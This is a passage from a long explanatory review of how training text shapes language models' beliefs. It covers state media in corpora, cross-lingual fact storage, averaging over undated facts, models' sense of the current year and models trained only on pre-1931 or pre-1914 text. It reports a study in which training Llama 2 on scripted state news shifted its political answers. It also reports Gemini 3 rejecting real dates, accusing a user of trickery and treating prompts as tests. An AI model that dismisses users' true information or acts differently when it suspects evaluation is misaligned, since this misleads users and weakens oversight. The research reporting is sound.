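Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large web corpora for pages from state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These pages make up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text, 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian and 7.7 per cent of the Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. The share is between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent in English and 0.2 per cent in Chinese. The Nynorsk pages all come from editorially independent outlets, while more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian pages come from outlets under state control.

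Counting only the outlets' own websites misses text that other sites copy. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched 189 million Chinese web pages from CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long stretches of wording shared with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million pages (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites.

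Official wording may therefore appear on thousands of apparently unrelated sites in a predictor's training text. This is the earlier problem of a hundred writers repeating one rumour, except that one organisation wrote the text.

### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers using Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They further trained separate copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period, or ordinary web pages. They then trained each copy to follow instructions in English and asked it about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

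After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. Training on other state news or on web pages also had some effect, but a smaller one. After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy, while the original model and the one trained on web pages said that it was. The comparison with other state news is the most informative, because it suggests that the effect of scripted news did not come only from its subject and language.

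This experiment, like those with implanted claims, probably exaggerates the effect the same text would have in a full corpus, partly because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it more.

Tests of commercial models are consistent with the same influence but cannot isolate it. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, against 52.8 per cent for questions on other subjects. The researchers also tested models' answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government and institutions more favourably in its own language than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers repeated the tests on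 current models.

### One store or several

A model could give different answers in two languages because it learned separate associations in each, such as one between the Russian word for radio and Popov. Or it could store both Popov and his Italian rival Guglielmo Marconi in a form shared across languages, with the language of the question determining late in processing which name it gives.

Most evidence on this comes from undisputed facts, about which models also give contradictory answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that the answers of four models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4, varied systematically with the language of the question. Different answers in different languages are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned two sides of a dispute.

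According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), models process an undisputed fact in much the same way in most of their layers, whatever the language, and mistakes tend to arise in the last few, when they switch to the language of the answer. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes the shared stage as close to English, with a later translation into the other language. *PolyFact* (2026) found that when this translation fails, the correct answer ranks high inside the model in its English form but far down the list in the target language. Further training that rewarded consistency reduced the problem.

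Networks can also store the same fact separately for each language. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) found that some networks did this very early in training in a controlled setting. Whether they did so depended on how informative the language was about the fact and how easily the network could detect the language. Language is most informative for contested claims, so these may be more likely than ordinary facts to be stored separately for each language.

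The answers about inventions offer some indirect evidence that models draw on a store of information shared across languages. Models named Popov in nearly half of their answers in languages other than Russian. Guey and colleagues also found that when a question named two claimants, the share of answers that gave one person all the credit fell from 11.2 to 3.1 per cent. Models evidently contain information about many rivals whom they do not mention unprompted. Researchers could test for a shared store directly by asking a base model about the radio in Russian and English and comparing its middle layers. If Popov is equally prominent there in both languages and the difference appears only near the end, the model is drawing on a shared store and the language of the question affects the answer only in the late layers.

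### What developers change

Developers influence these answers before, during and after training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's training text. It argues that Russian web pages on certain topics disproportionately present the official view because the law suppresses alternatives. Such a filter changes which view is most common in the training text.

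In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how positive its own descriptions were. The ratings varied with the language of the prompt and the region where the developer was based. Models were relatively favourable to supporters of China's government when prompted in Chinese, and to critics of the West when prompted in Russian. Results in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another.

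The title attributes the differences to the creators, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of a developer's choices from those of the languages in its corpus. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up an unusually large share of its training data.

Comparing models in the same language makes a developer's influence easier to see. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 per cent of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which is one possible reason for the difference. Such restrictions affect an assistant's answers regardless of what its base model learned.

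### What a Russian question should predict

The many-authors view easily explains the basic pattern, because someone who asks a question in Russian will probably get an answer from a Russian speaker. The narrated-worlds view can explain it in a similar way, by whichever account of a dispute the text presents. Neither view explains the side effects of training on scripted Chinese news as well. The change carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the training text, but Japanese writers have no special reason to agree with Chinese state newspapers. The change seems to have followed shared tokens more than any inference about who was writing, as sceptics would expect.

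The war in Ukraine is harder for sceptics to explain. If official views dominate Russian text about the war, a model that follows the majority of similar pages should lean towards Russia in Russian, yet all three models together leaned clearly towards Ukraine. English text may have shaped what the models draw on in every language. Post-training could also be responsible, since training on English manifestos shifted opinions in four other languages. Testing multilingual base models on Chupilkin's statements would help separate these explanations. If the base models lean towards Russia in Russian and the assistants built from them do not, the lean towards Ukraine comes from post-training.

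Defenders of the actual-world view can point out that a complete model of the world includes the facts of the dispute, such as who governs Crimea, who claims it and which states recognise the claim. Their view requires a model to answer those questions consistently across languages, but not the question of who ought to have Crimea. GPT-4's two answers about Crimea nearly meet that standard. Contradictory answers about undisputed facts are a bigger problem for this view, although if a model retrieves the correct answer and then fails to translate it, that is still evidence of a store of facts shared across languages.

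State media are a hard case for the hidden-variable view because most of what they publish may be accurate. A state news agency also reports football results and the weather. If a network infers a writer's reliability on one subject from the writer's record on others, as this view holds, accurate football reports could make it more likely to treat the agency's political claims as true.

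## Facts that change over time in undated training text

Two pages that name different presidents of the same country can both be right if they were written ten years apart. This differs from a dispute between a state news agency and its critics over an election result, where at least one side is wrong. Judging how reliable each page's writer is does not resolve the conflict over the president, because neither writer lied, made a mistake or wrote fiction. Knowing when each page was written does resolve it, but developers usually train models on the text of a page without its date.

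### How a model without dates averages

Suppose a town has had three mayors, and a corpus that ends in 2023 contains 1,000 sentences saying who the mayor is. Each sentence was true when its author wrote it.

| Mayor | In office | Sentences per year | Share of all sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2006–2015 | 50 | 50 |
| Baker | 2016–2021 | 50 | 30 |
| Cole | 2022–2023 | 100 | 20 |

If t is the year in which a text's author is writing, the best prediction is

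P(answer | question) = Σₜ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

This is the mixture formula with years in place of sources. The year determines the answer, but without it the best possible prediction gives Adams a probability of 50 per cent, Baker 30 and Cole 20. A predictor that outputs its most probable answer will therefore output Adams, who left office eight years before the corpus ends. Cole is the least probable answer despite getting twice as much coverage per year as the others.

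This predictor ignores the date and has an average loss of 1.49 bits per sentence, whereas a predictor that knows the year has no loss. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) derives the general result that a model with dates can reduce its loss to the uncertainty that remains within each year.

Undated text still contains clues to when it was written. Suppose the sentence about the mayor follows a mention of the town's new tram line, which appears in 2 per cent of texts from Adams's years, 10 per cent from Baker's and 60 per cent from Cole's. Cole's probability then rises from 20 to 75 per cent. A question without context contains few such clues, so the answer depends mostly on how much people wrote in each period.

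### Restoring the dates

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "averaging" for this problem in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They built a test, TempLAMA, from the public database Wikidata, with 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. They then further trained T5, a Google model that fills in missing words, on news articles from 2010 to 2018.

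The study compared three ways of doing this. One model trained on all the articles without dates. Nine others each trained on a single year's articles. The last trained on all the articles, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one.

| Training | Missing names and dates in news, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
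|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 33.4 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model with a year prefix | 32.1 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix improved scores on changing facts from the training period by only 1.5 points. The benefit was larger in a bigger model and absent in a small one, perhaps because storing facts separately for each year takes more capacity.

The pattern of errors is better evidence of averaging than the totals are. The model without dates did better than the single-year models on answers that had stayed the same for a long time, and worse on answers that lasted less than five years. It also tended to give the most newsworthy answer from the whole period. It named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, though she took office in 2016, and Michael Bloomberg as head of New York City's government in 2016, though he had already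 left. Averaging can therefore produce answers from after the year in question as well as from before it.

Dates also made the model easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the model without dates improved on that year but got worse on earlier ones, because the new facts conflicted directly with the old. The model with the date prefix got only slightly worse on earlier years, as long as new articles made up no more than 60 per cent of the mix.

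A publication date is only a rough guide to the period an article describes, since an article from 2017 may be about the 1960s. But few sentences offer a better one, as only 3.9 per cent of those in the news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest benefit from keeping web addresses and other signs of a news article's country of origin in the training text. It suggests that publication dates could similarly separate the competing answers to "Who is the president?"

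### Setting the clock after training

Developers rarely want to retrain a model from scratch with dates, so Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tried to change which period an existing model answers from. They used Wikipedia tables to generate 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran until September 2022, but the model's answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

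They compared several remedies on the 70-billion-parameter version, using the same kind of word-overlap score.

| Method | Score against 2022 answers | Score against 2021 answers | Score against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt that names 2022 and gives five examples | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Further training on answers from 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
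| Further training on the latest answer the model knew | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

The last column shows that the original model often gave an answer that had once been right. The scoring in that column is lenient, though, because the average question had about 16 different answers, so even a poor guess had many chances to share words with one of them.

The further training used 5,000 questions that didn't mention a year, and the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, but the score for 2022 still rose by 62 per cent. The training seems to have changed P(t | question), the weight the model gives to each period, more than what it knew about any period. Consistent with this, the score against the best-matching year hardly moved, and a control that trained the model on answers from randomly chosen years did not shift it towards the present. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model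 on answers from 2010, its score for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times the original.

However, the model did better when trained towards 2019 than towards 2022. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too little text about the latest events had appeared before the corpus ended. This explanation is consistent with Dhingra and colleagues' observation that web corpora contain more documents from recent years than from earlier ones. In the example of the mayors, Cole has the most sentences per year but the fewest in total.

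Newer models still have a version of this problem. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that models answered French trivia questions about history better than questions about recent decades, though the decline was smaller in some larger models. The recent questions were more often about popular culture and news, so subject matter may explain part of the difference. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers with outdated information until the prompt includes a cue about time. It excludes cases where the new answer stays improbable even with the cue, so these errors do not come from a failure to learn the new fact. The paper suggests that models give the older answers because those appear more often in the training text, but it tests this only indirectly.

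A model also has to infer from the question how recent the answer needs to be. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how quickly their answers go out of date. Models had more difficulty with questions whose answers changed more often, and with those where the rate of change depended on the context.

### Two versions of the current year

A model that answers with facts from 2019 doesn't necessarily treat 2019 as the present in other ways. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two measures of the year a model treats as the present and found that they gave different results.

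Their first test uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was" or "were". If the year is in the future, it should predict "will". They gave models this phrase with each year from 1950 to 2050 and looked for the first year at which the past tense became less probable than the present and future combined. Across 13 base models, that year differed from the date the training text ended by an average of 0.85 years. It was 2020 for GPT-NeoX, whose text ended in September 2020, and 2022 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose text ended in December 2023. An earlier method, based on finding the period whose documents a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

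Their second test prompts the model for the year directly, for example by having it continue a story about the current year from the words "The year is". Base models did badly. The smaller of two OLMo 2 models gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across differently worded prompts.

Another test used 18 facts whose answers change regularly, in phrases such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". Base models completed only 4 per cent of these with the answer that was current when their training text ended, and 81 per cent with a real but older answer. The words "most recent" are little help in predicting the current answer, because text written in 2012 uses them for the London Olympics.

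| Test of OLMo 2 | Base models | After supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Year at which the tense changes | 2023 and 2024 | About the same |
| Year stated when asked | 2011 and 2016, varying with the wording | 2023, whatever the wording |
| Latest holder or event | Current in 4% of answers | Current in 25%; declined to answer in 54% |

The tense test probably works so well because it finds the end of the corpus instead of its middle. Hardly anyone writes "In 2015 there will be" after 2015, while people go on writing "In 2015 there was" for years, so the past tense dominates for every year except the last few. Tense doesn't help with the mayor question, because "The mayor is Adams" and "The mayor is Cole" are both in the present tense.

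The test also does not show that a model has worked out what year it is. The researchers counted how often each tense directly followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's training text. These counts alone gave 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second, close to the 2021–22 and 2023–24 that the models gave. When the researchers replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 still preferred the past tense, although those games took place more than two years after its training text ended. The model had learned which tense goes with which number, but did not apply this to events.

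### Where the stated year comes from

The year the model gave became consistent during supervised finetuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example responses. To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the examples. After they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model answered 2021 for every wording of the question. After they added 200 to the years in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

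The two versions of the current year also depend on different parts of the network. In the larger OLMo 2 model, a single direction in the activations at the end of the year's digits controlled the tense across many layers. Copying its value from a sentence with another year changed the verb's tense to match that year. For the direct question, the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording, and the researchers found no common mechanism.

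This makes it hard to update what a model treats as the present. The researchers took a small OLMo 2 model trained with the current year in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 in that prompt. The model stated the year it was given in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its tense-based year matched in only 1.7 per cent, or six of the 351. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. For example, a model told that it is 1988 will say so, but will still continue "In 2005 there" with "was".

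Directly editing the model's weights could move either year but not both at once. Larger models sometimes did better with a prompt alone. A 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 always stated the right year and changed its tense to match for 53.3 per cent of the years. Greater size did not reliably help, though, because the 9-billion-parameter version also always stated the right year but matched the tense for only 1.1 per cent.

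### How "in 2010" selects an answer

A question can avoid the problem of the default by stating a time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. The year in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is a temporal anchor, a stated time that determines which answer is correct. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced what the anchor does inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used TempLAMA facts for which a model correctly gave different answers for at least two years.

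They first looked for where the year enters the calculation. Language models use attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so they blocked attention between selected tokens, a few layers at a time. When they stopped the tokens of Ronaldo's name from drawing on "2010", the correct answer became less probable, mainly when the block was in the early to middle layers. Stopping the last word, "for", from drawing on "2010" had the same effect from the middle layers onwards. Blocking attention between "played" and the year made much less difference.

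The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one of which goes through the name. When the researchers copied the activations at the end of "Ronaldo" from the 2010 sentence into the 2020 sentence, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the player's other clubs barely changed. To check whether the copied activations carried only the year, regardless of the person, the researchers estimated a general 2010 signal from sentences about other people. That signal produced at most about a quarter of the effect. By the end of the name, then, the model mostly represents Ronaldo as of 2010 rather than Ronaldo and a separate date.

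That representation leaves open which fact about Ronaldo the model will give. The verb phrase determines which attention heads, the separate channels within each attention layer, read the representation. Cutting off the heads most sensitive to the verb phrase changed 52 to 67 per cent of the correct predictions, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for similar heads chosen at random.

In the other route, information about the year moves directly to the last word of the prompt, bypassing the name, and later processing at that position turns it into a preference for one club. Copying only this signal from one sentence to the other restored 37 to 49 per cent of the difference between the two answers. The copying had almost no effect when the researchers prevented the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, from responding to the signal.

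Both routes helped with most questions, and their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 per cent of the combined effect for political and other positions, but only 20 to 46 per cent for sports teams, and nobody has explained this difference.

Because the researchers chose facts that the models already got right, the experiment shows how selection works when it succeeds but does not measure how often it succeeds. It also covers only English sentences that begin with the year. The order matters because a model processing a name can use only the words that come before it, so the route through the name would not be available in "Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010".

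### Chatbots that reject the date

Deployed chatbots often have the date in their system prompt, which should settle the matter. Several users have recorded cases where it did not.

In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5's reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. In the post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the user wrote that challenging the model produced an apology and then a statement that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

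Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a longer argument with Gemini 3 in November 2025 about whether it was 2025. In a post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* says that news articles, images and screenshots of search results did not change its answer. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it could search the web.

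Web access did not always help. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, reports that Gemini 3 correctly named the head of the US Department of War, but the visible summary of its reasoning described search results from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. In its reasoning on another question, the model took the date in the prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter post, reports a similar case. While editing a factual article about recent events in AI, the model treated it as fiction, partly because the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025.

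These reactions make some sense for a text predictor. If the training text ends in 2024, any document in it that presents 2026 as today is a novel, a forecast, a satire or a hypothetical exercise, and a model that has learned this will classify real news from 2026 the same way. The narrated-worlds view explains this well, because the date is evidence about which kind of world the text describes. However, the suspicion of being tested may come from post-training, and these individual reports about one company's models don't measure how often the problem occurs.

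Missing knowledge cannot explain every case. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite a post by the programmer Simon Willison about Google's image model Nano Banana. The model treated December 2024 as a future date, although its documented training text ran to June 2025. This looks more like a default assumption about the current date that is too early.

Models can also make errors about time even when they state the date correctly. In January 2026, Futurism asked whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no, gave the correct date, added that next year would therefore be 2027, and began to correct itself. ChatGPT made the same mistake and also corrected it. A model might well make this mistake if it can state the year but still follows older patterns elsewhere, as OLMo 2 did in its verb tenses, but nobody has traced the cause in these chatbots.

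Developers can correct particular errors without changing the model's default. In May 2025, Google fixed its AI search summaries after they gave the wrong current year, according to Android Authority (2025). Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, as copied on the website Tabbit, tell the model to use the date it has been given when searching, and add, "Remember it is 2026 this year." Such instructions matter because a wrong default can lead a chatbot to deny real events. In a *Wired* test described in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), some chatbots gave badly wrong answers about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, including one that began, "That didn't happen."

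### One world with many dates

Models evidently store facts about the same world at many different dates. For example, a model can name either Real Madrid or Juventus as Ronaldo's club, depending on the year given. But models have no settled default for questions that don't state a year. Tests of the same base models put the year they treat as the present at 2023 or 2024 based on verb tense, around 2011 to 2016 based on direct questions, and at scattered earlier years based on the latest known events.

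Training on text gives a model little reason to settle on one date as the present. Documents are written at different times, and a model that always assumed 2023 would predict the text of a 2012 page badly. A full account of the world includes its history, so a model that knows all three mayors and when they served has the facts right, even if it names Adams by default. The actual-world view fails here only if it also requires the model to know who is mayor now.

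Sceptics can easily explain the default, because a model tends to give the answer that appears most often in its training text. The effect of temporal anchors is harder for them to explain, unless the corpus often states the answer next to the year. Researchers could test this with a player who joined a club in 2009 and left in 2018, by asking about a year such as 2013 that never appears in the corpus near the names of both the player and the club. If the model still named the right club, it would have to be using the start and end dates.

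The hidden-variable view needs a variable for time that is separate from the one for reliability. A careful reporter who named Adams in 2012 was as reliable as one who named Cole in 2023. A predictor that treated the outdated name as evidence of carelessness would overestimate the chance of mistakes in the rest of the article.

A model would do better to treat Adams's name as a sign of the article's date, and to expect the rest of the article to be from his time too. There is some evidence that models do this. Further training on answers from 2022 moved Llama 2's answers to unrelated questions towards that year, and in the experiment with archaic bird names, a model began to describe the United States as it was in the 1880s. A direct test would be to give a base model a text that names one town's mayor in 2012, then ask for the mayor of another town. If the model names the second town's 2012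 mayor, it has inferred one date for the whole text, but if it names whichever mayor of that town appears most in the training text, it is averaging over each fact separately.

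## What models trained only on old text believe

A corpus that ends in 1850 was written before doctors had settled what causes cholera. Researchers have planted false claims in modern corpora, but old text already contains the errors of a whole society, along with whatever evidence people then had against them. Training a model only on such text is therefore a natural experiment that tests whether the model learns the era's picture of the world, errors included, or corrects some of them and learns a more accurate one.

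Developers have built several models trained only on old text. None of the evaluations published with them tests whether a model ever corrects the false beliefs of its era, but they do show how such a test could go wrong.

### talkie-1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It was the largest model of its kind that they knew of in April 2026. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

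The team behind talkie also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie did about as well as the modern model on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of what a model learns from prediction therefore seems to depend little on when its text was written.

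To see where talkie's knowledge stops, the researchers measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows gaps in the model's knowledge of later decades, but doesn't identify its errors about the period it was trained on.

talkie does not have a settled view from 1930 either. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. Asked who was president of the United States, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and at least once named James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. Undated text has the same effect here as in the example of the three mayors. If talkie gives an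 outdated account of a disease, it may be repeating a belief from 1860 that doctors had dropped by 1930.

### A model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of this text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. To test the model, they collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For models trained only on old text, loss on these events rose around each model's cutoff, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed fairly flat.

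They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events and checked the answers for correct details that the question had not given away.

| Chat model | Text ends | Earlier events: correct year and a correct detail (%) | Earlier events: a correct detail (%) | Later events: a correct detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

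The last column is only weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because a model that can say something correct about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most later events that had leaked in. The test is also a poor measure of mistaken beliefs, because it covers what happened and when, which people at the time usually knew.

### Leaks, scans and modern teachers

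Later text has got into these corpora despite filtering. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation, and the released model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to the way libraries date periodicals. A journal of the US House of Representatives that began in 1789 passed their filter with all its later volumes, and an early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

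Later text can also leak into the training data unnoticed. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Chinese model trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. A search for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. Liu's tests of the model itself revealed none of this. The model's loss on histories of China rose for later events, but the rise began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate its training text on the period end in 1820. Higher loss on later events therefore mainly reflects which sources a model trained on.

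Even a few notes like those in the medical book matter, because later text nearly always supports the view that came to be accepted. Suppose 20 passages in a corpus discuss the cause of a rare disease, and two of them give the explanation that later proved right. An ideal predictor would give that explanation a probability of 10 per cent. If two later passages supporting it leaked into the corpus, its share would rise to 4 in 22, or about 18 per cent, and the model would seem to have corrected for errors in the old text.

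Poor scans, by contrast, make a model less likely to notice that scattered facts fit the minority's explanation better, because it learns less from its sources. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Period corpora are also small by modern standards, so even if today's period models never corrected their era's mistakes, larger ones still might.

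Post-training adds another kind of modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first example questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made of words from a source passage written before 1914 and a short list of function words, although a Claude model wrote the first instructions to go with those answers.

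Base models avoid this influence but are harder to question. The talkie base model gave the correct year and a further detail for only 2.9 per cent of earlier events, compared with 34.5 per cent for the chat version. A better test of beliefs would compare the probabilities a base model gives to rival statements.

### Modern models in period dress

Training a model only on text from one period is expensive, so historians would prefer to have modern models imitate the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They dated the continuations with a classifier trained for the task, and its estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, whether the prompt contained one example or 20. After finetuning on about 2,000 passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini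 produced text whose estimated dates closely matched those of real books. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, did too.

Human experts were better at identifying the real period text. Given four answers to a question, they picked the real one as authentic 56 per cent of the time, an answer from a finetuned GPT-4o-mini 30 per cent of the time, and answers from the two models without finetuning the remaining 14 per cent. The researchers tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen et al., 2026) likewise found that models trained from scratch stay within the boundaries between periods better than finetuned ones.

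Newer commercial models are much better at period style. For *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopaedia published in 1897. On average, GPT-4o's answers read as 79 years too modern, and GPT-6 Astra's as four years too modern.

The researchers scored open models by comparing the probability of the authentic answer with those of several wrong or anachronistic ones. They also let models write their own answers and had Claude models judge the content.

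| Model | Method | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | Probability of the authentic answer | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | Probability of the authentic answer | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie, chat | Own answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The two methods measure different abilities, so only scores from the same method are comparable. The first tests whether a model's probabilities resemble those of the period's writing. The second requires only one suitable answer, which a model that reasons at length can plan and revise. Modern models still tend to exaggerate period traits, for instance by making female characters too pious.

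The comparison between talkie and its twin is the most direct evidence of how training text affects a model. talkie's advantage shows that its probabilities are closer to those of the period, but part of that advantage must come from style, because a model trained on web pages assigns low probability to old-fashioned phrasing even when it has the facts right.

### Beliefs that later generations overturned

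There is little direct evidence on mistaken beliefs. For their test with human experts, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about beri-beri, a disease that writers then often blamed on a fungus but that is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Another, from 1913, described a sunrise on the Moon, full of colours that would require an atmosphere. But the experts judged whether whole answers seemed authentic, not whether they contained the old belief, and the test did not include GPT-1914.

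*Chronologic* comes closer in one respect, because it takes its correct answers from the period's own books. For the same reason, it cannot identify a model whose understanding goes beyond those books. A model that rejected a textbook's mistaken explanation in favour of the right one would lose points.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model wrote in the style of a demographer and invented inconsistent numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews but a total of 82,000 in the whole province. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt named the topic, so they show that the models can reproduce the prejudice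 but not whether they favor it over the views of writers of the time who rejected it.

The best existing materials for a proper test come from the experiments in which modern models played Darwin and other historical figures. For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote 120 true statements that the character's era would probably have rejected and 120 false ones that it would have accepted. They tested these statements only on modern models, whose training text includes the outcome of each dispute.

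Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether period models can arrive at later discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation, but report no such result. The closest result comes from a programming test in which talkie was shown a few examples of code in Python, a language from the 1990s. It wrote a decoding function for a simple cipher by changing one plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the task didn't involve judging a disputed fact.

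We don't know whether a period model ever favours a view that was later proved right over the majority view of its day, because nobody has published a test that separates the two. The majority view in the surviving text may also differ from what most people believed. Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these models capture the surviving archive, not past minds or populations, and that literacy, genre and preservation shape what survives. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that digitisation and scanning can compound these biases. When Breen asked talkie about itself 70 times, it described mostly men, a surprising number of them in London, with professions that included physician and journalist.

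### Two kinds of minority view

Finding that talkie accepts one minority view that turned out to be right would prove little. Later text might have leaked into its training data, or the model might give unusual ideas more probability than their share of the text. A fair test therefore needs both minority views that turned out to be right and ones that turned out to be wrong.

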